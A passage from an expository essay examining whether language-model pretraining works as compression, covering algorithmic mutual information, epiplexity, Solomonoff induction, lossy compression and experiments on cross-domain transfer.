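K(X) + K(Y) − K(X,Y) = K(Y) − K(Y|X) = K(X) − K(X|Y).

Knowing X therefore saves as many bits in compressing Y as knowing Y saves in compressing X. The number of bits saved is also called algorithmic mutual information. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi find it remarkable that this symmetry holds for individual objects, without involving probabilities. That suits pretraining, which uses one particular corpus from an unknown distribution.

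Joint compression is also easy to approximate with a network. Code length is a sum over tokens, so including a second dataset only means adding more terms. (The step from ideal compressors to networks rests on Sutskever's view of gradient descent as a search for short programs, which the next section examines.)

### Two worked cases

Suppose K(X) is 8,000 bits, K(Y) is 5,000 and K(X,Y) is 10,000. Compressed separately, the files need 13,000 bits, 3,000 more than they need together, so they share 3,000 bits of information. A program that can read X needs only 2,000 more bits to output Y. If X is replaced with the results of 8,000 coin tosses unrelated to Y, its complexity is still about 8,000 bits, but access to it no longer reduces the number of bits needed for Y. The table ignores the logarithmic terms, which would come to a few dozen bits at this size. Its last two rows add a hypothetical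 practical compression method that encodes Y with access to X.

| | Related data (bits) | X is noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| K(X) | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| K(Y) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| K(X,Y) | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Shared structure | 3,000 | 0 |
| K(Y\|X) | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Code for Y from the real method | 2,100 | 5,100 |
| Regret | 100 | 100 |

The regret is 100 bits in both columns. In both cases no short program could have gotten much more help from X, but in the second X was no help at all. Low regret means that the method made good use of whatever help X offered. Whether X is useful for Y depends on the data, and the theorem doesn't settle that. Premise 2 therefore needs both the theorem and the empirical claim that internet text has a lot in common with the tasks people care about.

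Not every shared bit helps with the task, either. If Y is a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, a model of English saves many bits on the wording of the reviews but at most one bit on each label. The blog post *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* points out that K(Y) in Sutskever's argument should mean the complexity of the labels given the inputs. With that correction, all 3,000 bits would be saved on the labels.

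Nobody can measure those savings exactly, but Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured something close to K(Y|X) in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They then looked for short programs that could use a pretrained model's weights without counting them toward the program's length, just as K(Y|X) doesn't count X. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

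The pretraining was essential to these results. The same methods got a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, to 67.6% after pretraining but only to 1.1% when its weights were random. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure the complexity of the task without a pretrained model, since that would mean finding the shortest stand-alone program that solves school mathematics problems. They therefore have an upper limit on the second term of K(Y) − K(Y|X) but no figure for the first. A pretrained model can also need a large added program to reach its best score. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, the score on GSM8K stopped rising only when the added program reached about six gigabytes, which is more information than a few hints about the format of the answers would provide.

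### The gap for small tasks

The guarantee weakens when a real model replaces the ideal compressor. Suppose a model's joint code for X and Y is *r* bits longer than K(X,Y). The model uses at least about K(X) bits on X, so by the chain rule it uses at most about K(Y|X) + *r* bits on Y. In the first worked case, with *r* = 100, Y takes at most 2,100 bits. With *r* = 3,000, Y could take 5,000 bits, as many as it would need without X. The guarantee is therefore useful only if *r* is smaller than the shared structure.

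In pretraining, the excess is very large compared with any one task. Suppose a model trained on ten trillion tokens has a code within 0.001 bits per token of the shortest possible. That would be very hard to achieve, since the loss of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code has been falling by about 230 times that amount every year. Yet over ten trillion tokens, 0.001 bits per token adds up to ten billion bits. A task file of a million tokens takes only 16 million bits uncompressed, at 16 bits per token. The model could therefore gain nothing from X on this task and 600 others of the same size and still be within 0.001 bits per token of the shortest code.

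The ideal compressor doesn't have this problem, because the logarithmic term in the chain rule is roughly a hundred bits even for a corpus of this size. The problem arises with a real model because its excess grows with the corpus while the task stays small.

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, ran into the same difficulty from another direction. They studied text classification tasks that can be turned into sentence completion. To judge a film review, for instance, one can add "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of words like "good" and "boring". If a model's loss is within ε of the minimum, they proved that its classification loss on such a task is at most

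τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

Here τ is the loss that would remain even with perfect word probabilities, B limits how heavily the classifier may weight any one word, and γ is roughly the share of the pretraining text that resembles the task. Dividing by γ covers the worst case, in which all the model's errors fall on the task. As the paper notes, a task that makes up 0.001 of the data could have 1,000 times the average excess loss.

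With an excess of 0.001 bits (0.00069 in the natural units of the formula) and B = 1, the square root is 0.12 for a task that makes up a tenth of the data, 1.2 for one that makes up a thousandth, and about 118 for one that makes up a ten-millionth, like the million-token file above. The last two figures give no useful guarantee, because a classifier that gives every input a score of zero has a loss of 1 on the usual scale.

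### What could close the gap

The simplest fix is to assume that a model's errors are spread evenly over the text. Saunshi and colleagues show that if the errors are random and independent of the context, the penalty for rare tasks nearly disappears, and they expect real errors to be more even than the worst case. But there is evidence that errors are not close to perfectly even. In *Intuitions on language models*, a set of slides from his time at OpenAI, Jason Wei sorts 202 benchmark tasks by how performance changes as models grow. Performance rose smoothly on 29% of the tasks and stayed flat on 22%, while on 33% it was poor in small models and improved only beyond a certain size. Average loss would have fallen over the same range of sizes.

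More plausibly, most tasks depend on structure that is useful in many other places. If a regularity saves one bit per hundred tokens, it saves 100 billion bits over ten trillion tokens, so a model with an excess of ten billion bits can be missing at most a tenth of that saving. A regularity that saves one bit per million tokens saves only ten million bits in total, and the model could lack it entirely. English grammar and everyday facts about objects and people are surely of the first kind. The grammar of a language with a few hundred pages online is of the second kind, except where it resembles the grammar of better-documented languages.

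If this is right, premise 2 has to be narrower than it sounds. A model that compresses near-optimally will have learned the widely used parts of a task, but it may lack the parts specific to that task. Even a model that has all the parts may not be able to combine them.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace average loss with a measure closer to what post-training needs. If a developer can draw *N* answers from a model and keep the best one, the model only has to make good answers likely enough that one turns up in *N* attempts. Their measure, coverage, is good when the model rarely gives a response less than 1/*N* of the probability it has in the data. They prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for this sampling to succeed, and that next-token training can achieve it even when the total excess loss over a long answer is large.

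Their simplest example shows how code length can exaggerate a failure. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 trials, and a training set of 500 trials doesn't include it. The model that best fits that data gives the event a probability of zero, so the event's code length and the model's expected loss are both infinite. But the model still predicts 999 out of 1,000 trials correctly.

This only partly closes the gap. Chen and colleagues assume that the pretraining data already contain good answers to the task with reasonable frequency, since otherwise there would be "little hope". They also average coverage over all prompts, so if only one prompt in ten million belongs to the task, a model can fail on all the task's prompts and its overall coverage will hardly change. For rare tasks, it is still necessary to assume something like widely reused structure.

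### Is compression only another name for prediction?

Sutskever conceded in the talk that one can explain what GPT models do without mentioning compression. They learn the conditional distribution of internet text, meaning which text tends to follow which. Suppose a prompt lists three English words, each followed by its Spanish translation, and then a fourth English word. Documents with a repeating pattern usually continue it, so a good predictor will supply the fourth translation. Because text allows this simpler explanation, he looked for support in images, where an OpenAI team had trained a network to predict pixels.

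The concession leads to a broader objection. If prediction and compression are equivalent, every statement about code lengths can be rewritten as one about probabilities, so good compression can't be the cause of good prediction. Sutskever more or less agreed, saying that one could make the same claim about joint training in terms of prediction, and that he found it more intuitive in terms of compression but didn't know why.

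Wei's *Some intuitions about large language models* gives an account of pretraining that hardly relies on compression. It describes next-word prediction as "massively multi-task learning". Completing "The capital of Denmark is" requires knowledge of the world, and completing "The word for 'pretty' in Spanish is" requires translation. After "First grade arithmetic exam: 3 + 8 + 4 =", the model has to add. Many of the tasks are odder, such as predicting that a comma comes next. On this view, developers did train the model to translate and add, because the corpus contained those tasks, mixed in with millions of others.

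This account removes much of the puzzle about tasks that occur in the corpus. Wei also acknowledges the gap for small tasks, writing the overall loss as a weighted sum in which grammar, sentiment analysis and mathematics each have a weight of about one ten-billionth. But the account doesn't explain why learning one task should help with another, since a model could in principle learn the same tasks as millions of separate tricks.

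The compression version of the argument does add something here, because it counts the length of the model as well as its errors. Suppose sums appear in exam papers, shop receipts and comments in computer code, and a procedure for addition again takes 1,000 bits. A model with a separate procedure for each setting needs 3,000 bits. A model with one shared procedure, plus 50 bits per setting to specify when to use it, needs 1,150. Both models make the same predictions on all three kinds of text, so they have the same loss, but the second gives a shorter description of the data.

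The two accounts differ when a fourth setting comes along, such as cricket scores. If each correct sum saves 11 bits, a new addition procedure shortens the total description only after 91 examples, while a 50-bit pointer to the existing procedure does so after five. A learner that favours short total descriptions should therefore need far fewer examples to pick up the new skill. This prediction about transfer follows from the multi-task account only if we also assume that the tasks share their machinery.

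So the redescription objection holds for loss but not for total description length. The argument goes beyond prediction only in its preference for one shared mechanism over many separate ones. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* later favored a version that starts with this preference, in a note from December 2025 that calls Sutskever's route through K(Y|X) needlessly complicated. In that version, X and Y are everything the learner has observed, and the goal from the outset is to find the shortest program that generates all of it.

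Sutskever has since said, in a November 2025 interview titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that real models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is consistent with the theorem, which compares a compressor only with others that have the same data, whereas people learn from different data. It is also what one would expect if the networks' regret is still large.

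## Whether trained networks approximate the ideal compressor

The guarantee in the previous section applies to a compressor that nobody can run. In his 2023 talk, Sutskever extended it to real networks by analogy, and premise 3 depends on that analogy. A neural network is a circuit whose weights determine what it computes, so setting the weights amounts to choosing a program. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, is then a search over programs. A larger network can do anything a smaller one can, much as the ideal compressor can run any other compressor as part of its own program. Sutskever therefore expected regret to shrink as networks grow.

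Networks can express a wide range of programs. Fortnow (2026) notes in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that a frontier model has only about a hundred layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in a row. But a model that writes down intermediate results and reads them back can carry out any polynomial-time computation, which is one where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Pretraining is more restrictive because the model must make each prediction in a single pass through its layers.

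The analogy also omits some differences between the ideal compressor and a trained network. The ideal compressor has unlimited time, and its total code length for two files is almost the same whichever file comes first. It also finds the shortest program by definition, whereas gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it.

### What a time limit changes

Encryption shows how a search can fail even when a short, fast program exists. Suppose a file has a million records, each containing an encrypted random 128-bit message followed by the message itself, all encrypted with the same 128-bit key. A program that includes the key can compute every message from its encrypted form, which saves 128 million bits. Decryption is quick, but a learner that could find the key from the examples would have broken the cipher. Fortnow uses an example of this kind to show that efficient learning cannot, in general,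 find the best model of its data.

The order of the data can matter just as much. Suppose a file lists two random 1,000-bit prime numbers and then their product. A model that can multiply needs about 2,000 bits for the primes and almost none for the product. If the product comes first, it takes about 2,000 bits. The primes then follow from it in principle, but a model that cannot factor large numbers needs hundreds more bits to encode them.

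Time-limited versions of the chain rule do not hold in general, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, and this undermines Sutskever's use of the rule. They conclude that classical Kolmogorov complexity "is not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning".

More encouragingly, their survey describes many settings in which an algorithm that can tell structured data from random data is enough to build one that learns. But the most general learning problems, which cover every kind of data that an efficient program can generate, are intractable if standard cryptography is secure. Web text is not encrypted, and Goldberg and colleagues expect narrower problems to be easier. The negative results therefore imply that pretraining's success depends on something about text and networks that the general theory doesn't supply,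 not that pretraining fails.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the time limit into the definition of information. Let X be a random dataset and T a limit on running time. Among all programs P that can both calculate probabilities for the data and generate samples within that limit, take the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities. The epiplexity of X (short for "epistemic complexity") is the first term for the best program:

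S_T(X) = |P*|.

The time-bounded entropy is the second term:

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with a given amount of computing time can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. Kolmogorov complexity combines the two in a single number. A million random digits have very high Kolmogorov complexity, but their epiplexity is close to zero because there is nothing in them to learn.

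A pseudorandom generator shows what the time limit does. It is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. Limiting the running time hardly changes that figure, because the generator is fast. Yet an observer without the seed can't predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the time-bounded entropy is almost the full million bits and the epiplexity is about constant. (The program can't simply contain the seed, since the definition averages over all seeds.)

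Fortnow also proves that if an efficient model predicts the generator's output at least as well as uniform guessing does, the model must be almost exactly uniform. Both proofs assume that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to explain three cases in which the classical theory seems to contradict experience. In one, the theory implies that a deterministic program can't add more information to its input than the few bits that describe the program. But DeepMind's AlphaZero starts with only the rules of chess, which fit in a few hundred bytes, and by playing against itself produces tens of millions of weights that encode superhuman play. Finzi and colleagues explain that computation can create information for an observer with limited time, who could not have worked out the result from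 the rules.

They tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule that takes only eight bits to specify sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Apparent randomness | Learnable structure |
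|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Does not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Falls slowly throughout | Medium | High |

The second paradox is about the order of the data, which hardly matters in the classical theory. Yet language models compress English better from left to right than from right to left. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the moves after it. The first format is easier because the model can get the position by playing through the moves, while the second requires it to infer the moves from the final position.

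The harder format, which gave the position first, had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. The team then took models trained on each format and trained them further on two new tasks. Both groups of models did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder format were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. So the models learned more that was useful on other tasks from the format that compressed less well.

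The third paradox concerns the belief that a predictor can learn no more than the process that generated its data. In Sutskever's detective story, for instance, the novelist doesn't have to solve the case, because a novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues. In a mathematical version, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the network received the table with some entries missing. The program only had to look up probabilities, while the network learned to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does this.

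In another case, Rule 54, the best networks with modest compute predicted the final row directly, and their estimated description length grew with compute. They were probably learning a catalogue of moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of compute, networks that wrote out intermediate rows compressed better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to apply the simple rule step by step.

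This complicates Sutskever's claim that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor. Below the threshold, extra compute improved compression but made the learned program longer, and so less like the shortest one. Finzi and colleagues think such a sudden simplification is unusual and expect more compute to reveal more structure in natural data.

The time limit also helps the compression argument. With unlimited time to compute, the shortest description of the world's text might be the laws of physics and some starting conditions, with no explicit grammar or geography. A network can't simulate the world from physics, so it has to find regularities at the level of words, people and places, which are also the ones useful for downstream tasks.

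### Measuring structure in text, chess and images

The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area under the training curve and above the final loss. For the fast learner in the earlier table, subtracting the final loss leaves 12, 4, 1, 0 and 0 bits per token over the five batches of a million tokens, so the model absorbed an estimated 17 million bits of structure. Encoding all five million tokens with the finished model would take the other 20 million bits of the total.

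By the same calculation, the slow learner absorbed 30 million bits, even though it trained on the same text and ended with the same loss. The definition resolves this discrepancy by using the model with the shortest total description, which is the fast learner, at 37 million bits against the slow learner's 50 million. But a badly tuned training run can still make a dataset seem to contain more for a model to learn than it does.

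This estimate isn't rigorous, because it relies on the chain rule, which fails under time limits. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method called requential coding, in which a student network trains on text generated by a teacher network. Each step adds to the code roughly the number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's text with the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. The result is an explicit code for the student network that doesn't store any particular text. Requential coding is usually two to ten times slower to compute than the training-curve estimate. The training-curve estimate tends to be several times larger, but the two methods generally rank datasets in a similar order.

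With the stricter method, they compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using models of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images, but epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. Over 99% of the information in the images was effectively random for the models, much of it in the exact brightness of individual pixels.

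They also made estimates for much larger datasets, using published scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. For a dataset of D tokens and unlimited compute, their formula is

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β),

in natural units, where β and D₀ are constants fitted to each kind of data. A smaller β means that the loss falls more slowly as data are added. For a trillion tokens, their constants give about 90 billion bits for text, or 3% of all the information in it. Images of 32 by 32 pixels come to about 5 billion bits, or 0.15%. Replacing raw pixels with a learned vocabulary of visual codes raises the figure for images to about 14 billion bits, so the format of the data matters as well as the content.

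These figures fit the observation that pretraining on text gives broader abilities than pretraining on images. They don't establish the cause, because epiplexity measures the amount of structure but not what that structure is useful for. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task.

For premise 3, epiplexity replaces an impossible standard with one that a real network could meet, the shortest total description within a compute budget. This doesn't prove that gradient descent meets the new standard. The estimates come only from neural networks trained in the usual ways, so they can't reveal a much shorter description that some other method would find. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the epiplexity of some datasets grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, but this lower bound is far slower than the growth they estimate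 for text.

### The dispute over Solomonoff induction

A more specific version of premise 3 is that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor, which averages over all programs that fit the data and gives shorter ones more weight. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject this. Their main premise is that the training loss rewards a model for matching the next-token probabilities in its data and has no term for programs or their lengths. They argue that more compute can improve the match but can't make the model perform a different kind of inference.

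Their evidence relies on a property of mixtures. If a predictor is a weighted average that gives some simple code a weight of *w*, its total code length exceeds the simple code's by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, however long the sequence. For the simple code, they chose a standard one that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. They set its weight at 0.10, which allows an excess of at most 3.32 bits. They then used 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, to predict streams of digits generated by a declared set of small programs.

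All 26 models exceeded the limit. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the simple code, the median model was 36.5 bits behind and the worst was 128 bits behind. Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the simple code a weight between about 1/100 and 1/8,000. Other models kept falling further behind. The results did not show that scale brings models closer to a mixture over programs.

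The weakest part of this test is the choice of 0.10. If the shortest program for the simple code were 100 bits long, the theorems would allow Solomonoff's predictor to trail the code by 100 bits, and the median model trails it by much less. The models that keep falling further behind are better evidence, but 256 symbols may be too few to distinguish a large fixed penalty from one that grows forever.

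The comparison also ignores the models' training data. Zenil and colleagues treat it as a flaw that the models give some probability to continuations the programs never produce, such as symbols outside the alphabet. But even Solomonoff's predictor, if conditioned on internet text, would give some probability to a comma or a new line after a string of digits. The developers or hosts had also compressed the weights of some of these models to as little as 1.9 bits each, which may have made their predictions worse.

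Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) took a more direct approach and, according to Zenil and colleagues, trained networks on sequences generated by universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. If the programs are random, each sequence appears in the training data about as often as Solomonoff's formula weights it. An ordinary prediction loss then pushes the network towards Solomonoff's predictor, even though program length isn't part of the loss. So the premise that the loss doesn't refer to programs is correct, but what a network learns also depends on the data and the network's own biases.

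The harder question is whether human text has a similar effect. Young and Witbrock have proposed treating transformers as bounded approximations of Solomonoff induction, and Wan and Mei have claimed that ordinary language model training approximates it. Zenil and colleagues point out that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes that the prior it constructs is already close to Solomonoff's, which is most of what the argument needs to show. They accept that a language model may learn real algorithms, but deny that the training objective alone makes it a Solomonoff predictor, and they seem to be right on that narrower point.

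### Pretraining as lossy compression

A group mostly at Princeton University and the AI company Cohere has tried to measure compression inside the network. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, treat pretraining as lossy compression, which discards detail permanently, as a JPEG does with an image. They use a theory called the information bottleneck. Let X be the input text, Y the text that follows and Z the network's internal activity while it reads X. A good representation keeps the information about X that helps to predict Y and drops the rest. Their score for this is

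optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z),

where I(A;B) is the number of bits that A gives about B. A score of 1 means that every bit the network keeps about its input is also a bit about what comes next.

They estimated these quantities by comparing the network's activity on 10,000 samples of web text with a set of random reference directions. They applied the method to saved copies of OLMo2 7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining. At first the network gained information about the coming text. Later, as the loss levelled off, it slowly discarded information about the input and its score approached 1. A 32-billion-parameter model did the same, but a one-billion-parameter model fluctuated and moved away from the optimum.

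Across 47 open models, the score had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. The amount of information about the following text, by itself, had almost no correlation with performance (0.08), while models that kept less information about individual input tokens tended to do better (−0.38). Performance correlated most strongly (0.76) with how well a model's internal activity distinguished answers that people preferred from answers they rejected. Post-training can improve this distinction, so the last result may reflect post-training more than compression in pretraining.

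The claim that pretraining reaches "optimal" compression is also narrower than it sounds. Conklin and colleagues could track contexts of at most four tokens, because longer ones recur too rarely to measure. They used a simplified limit because the exact one is harder to calculate. They also measured what the network keeps about its current input, not the length of the shortest description of the training data, so a network could score well and still be far from the ideal compressor. Earlier experiments found that small networks can generalise well without a compression phase.

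Nonetheless, lossy compression is a fair description of how pretraining treats the training text, and it is compatible with the lossless codes in the rest of the argument. The fast learner's code of 37 million bits recovers every word of its text. By the estimate above, about 17 million of those bits describe the trained network, and the other 20 million specify which of the network's predicted continuations actually occurred. After pretraining, the developer keeps the network and discards the other 20 million bits. The network alone can't reproduce the whole text, so it is a lossy summary.

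The prediction loss determines what goes into the summary. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, compares the loss to the rules of an audio format, which drop sounds that people can't hear. In pretraining, a detail is worth keeping if it helps predict other text. The spelling of a common name helps, as does a famous speech that many pages quote, but the order of items on one person's shopping list does not.

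### A test without pretraining

CompressARC, the puzzle solver described earlier, is a small test of whether gradient descent can find a useful short description. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the public training puzzles. For comparison, a brute-force search through possible rules, with no neural network, has scored 40% on a separate private set.

Liao and Gu have the network turn random numbers into coloured grids. Gradient descent minimises the sum of two code lengths, one for specifying the random numbers and the other for correcting the network's output until it matches the known grids. Information in the input lengthens the first code, so the network saves bits by using as little of it as possible.

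In one puzzle, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour each box according to its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps, CompressARC had the blue lines in the right places. By step 350 the boxes had the right colours, though the edges were still untidy and the output for the middle was still uncertain. Liao and Gu then examined the input that training had produced. Of its 18 components, 14 carried almost no information. In the other four, they found the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

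This is good evidence that gradient descent can find a compact description that also solves a new case, but the search sometimes fails. In some repeat runs on the same puzzle, one of the four useful components lost its information during training, and the system usually did not recover the correct answer. The network could still have represented the short description, but gradient descent had moved away from it.

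The descriptions are also longer than they appear. A complete program would include the network's 76,000 weights, which the sum leaves out as a constant. At 16 bits each, the weights take 1.2 million bits, while ten grids of the largest size, 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, take about 30,000 bits to write out directly. CompressARC therefore finds a short input for a hand-designed network whose own description is much longer than the puzzle.

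## Evidence that learning from one kind of data helps with another

Researchers can test premise 2 without finding the shortest program for any dataset. If datasets X and Y share structure, a network trained on X should encode Y in fewer bits, or do better at tasks based on Y, than the same network without that training. Ideally, the two networks would differ only in that training, but in the best-known result of this kind they differ in other ways too.

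### A text model that compresses pictures and speech

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model trained on websites, books and code, to compress photographs and recorded speech. According to their abstract, it reduced the photographs to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. The paper's detailed results show less compression by Chinchilla, to 48.0% for photographs and 21.0% for speech, but it still outperforms both formats.

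Chinchilla accepts only text, so the team converted the data into characters. They cut greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels from the photographs and joined the rows end to end, giving 2,048 bytes, one for each pixel's brightness. A byte has 256 possible values, but there are only 128 ASCII characters, so they halved each value, rounded down, and stored the lost bit separately. A pixel of brightness 131 became 65, the code for "A", with a 1 left over. They converted sound the same way, in pieces lasting a small fraction of a second. The model then predicted the resulting meaningless text token by token.

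These are the compressed sizes as a percentage of the original, leaving out the models' weights. The three small transformers trained only on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia.

| Model | Parameters | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 200,000 | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 |
| Small transformer | 800,000 | 21.7 | 185.1 | 131.1 |
| Small transformer | 3.2 million | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
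| Chinchilla | 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 |
| Chinchilla | 7 billion | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Leaving out the weights is fair here, as it was for K(Y|X), but there is no matched control. The small transformers made the images and speech larger, and the one that compressed Wikipedia best did worst on both. These transformers differ from Chinchilla in both size and training data, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters.

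Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed during the test, and its training data probably contained few if any photographs in this form. Delétang and colleagues therefore attribute the result to in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from the earlier part of its input. As they expected, compression improved quickly within each 2,048-byte piece. They did not measure how much of the saving came from this adaptation rather than from tendencies the model already had, such as predicting that neighbouring values will be similar. In either case, the model probably relied on a general skill at continuing sequences that it had learned from text, not knowledge of what photographs look like.

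Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, ran a better-controlled experiment on much smaller models of at most about 20 million parameters. They trained the models on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images or audio, or from equal mixtures of these, and tested them on a gigabyte of each kind from new sources. The models did well on the kinds of data they had trained on. The best one reduced text to 21.7% of its size, counting its own weights, while the standard compressor LZMA2 reduced it to 28.6%. On kinds of data missing from their training, the models did not beat standard compressors.

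The mixtures test Sutskever's thought experiment about joining two files almost directly. A model trained on 33 gigabytes of text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and an equal amount of images or audio, presumably because the other data took up some of the second model's limited capacity. Mixing did have one benefit, which was to prevent overfitting. Models trained only on images began to learn quirks of their training images, and adding text and audio prevented this.

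The contrast with Chinchilla is weak evidence for Sutskever's expectation that regret shrinks as networks grow, because neither study trained a large network both with and without text. PNG is also an easy format to beat. It compressed the photographs of faces that Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues used to 42.6% of their original size, while the newer JPEG-XL reached 26.0%.

### Predicting pixels

Sutskever offered a different experiment as direct validation of his theory. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Mark Chen, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a transformer called image GPT to predict low-resolution images pixel by pixel, with no labels. They froze the network and fitted a linear probe, a classifier that can only take weighted sums of the network's internal activity. A classifier this simple can identify the object in a picture only if the network has already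 done most of the processing needed to recognise it.

The probe was right 96.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Models that predicted pixels with lower loss also tended to give more accurate probes, as the compression argument predicts. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the largest model reached 72.0% with 6.8 billion parameters. SimCLR, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same photograph, reached 76.5% with 375 million parameters.

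Predicting pixels teaches a network about objects, but it was inefficient, probably because most of the loss comes from the effectively random detail that Finzi and colleagues found in small images.

### Shared features across languages

Different languages describe the same world, so they should share much more structure than text and photographs do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this shared structure inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) behind each answer. Much the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features selected the language of the reply. When the team replaced the feature for opposites with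 one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language.

Like the shared procedure for addition, this arrangement would help keep a joint code short. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. But the team traced the features in a simplified stand-in for the model, and they did not train a version without English to see how much harder French became to predict. The finding therefore establishes that the model shares features between languages, but not how many bits this saves.

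Even when two kinds of data share structure, training on the second can make a model worse at the first. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained on 300 billion tokens of English and then on German got worse at English.

### Code and reasoning

Many developers believe that code in the pretraining data improves reasoning in ordinary language. Code spells out procedures step by step, and a model can't predict it well without keeping track of what each variable refers to. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues reported that adding code improved reasoning scores in natural language by up to 8.2% relative to pretraining on text alone. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), another controlled comparison, found gains in mathematics and in semantic parsing, which is translating sentences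 into a formal notation.

The benefit varies by task. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares nine pretraining mixtures in which code made up 25%, 35% or 45% of the data. Models trained on more code tended to score higher on science questions and on a test of social reasoning, but lower on physical reasoning, perhaps because code rarely describes physical objects. Results differed even between tests of the same skill. At one billion parameters, the correlation between the share of code and accuracy was −0.68 on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, and 0.25 on a second. With only nine mixtures, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level, so most of this pattern could be due to chance.

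Stern and colleagues trained a model briefly on code before its main training on web text, using 1% of the computing budget for this first stage. The model's score on a suite of 22 benchmarks rose from 0.088 to 0.104. They also ran a control that such comparisons often lack, replacing the code with a different collection of web text, and the score rose from 0.088 to 0.106. The improvement was therefore not specific to code, and it appeared only at the smallest budget they tried.

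### Brackets before English

Some researchers train networks on data with no meaning before training them on text, which they call pre-pretraining. This method is useful for testing premise 2 because a short program generates the data, so the experimenter knows exactly what structure they contain.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on sequences of brackets before training them on text. In the most successful version, every bracket that opens must eventually close, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". To predict such a sequence, a network has to keep track of which brackets are still open, much as a reader keeps track of a subject until its verb appears. After about 30 million tokens of brackets, a one-billion-parameter model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match the loss of a model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text, a saving of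 33%.

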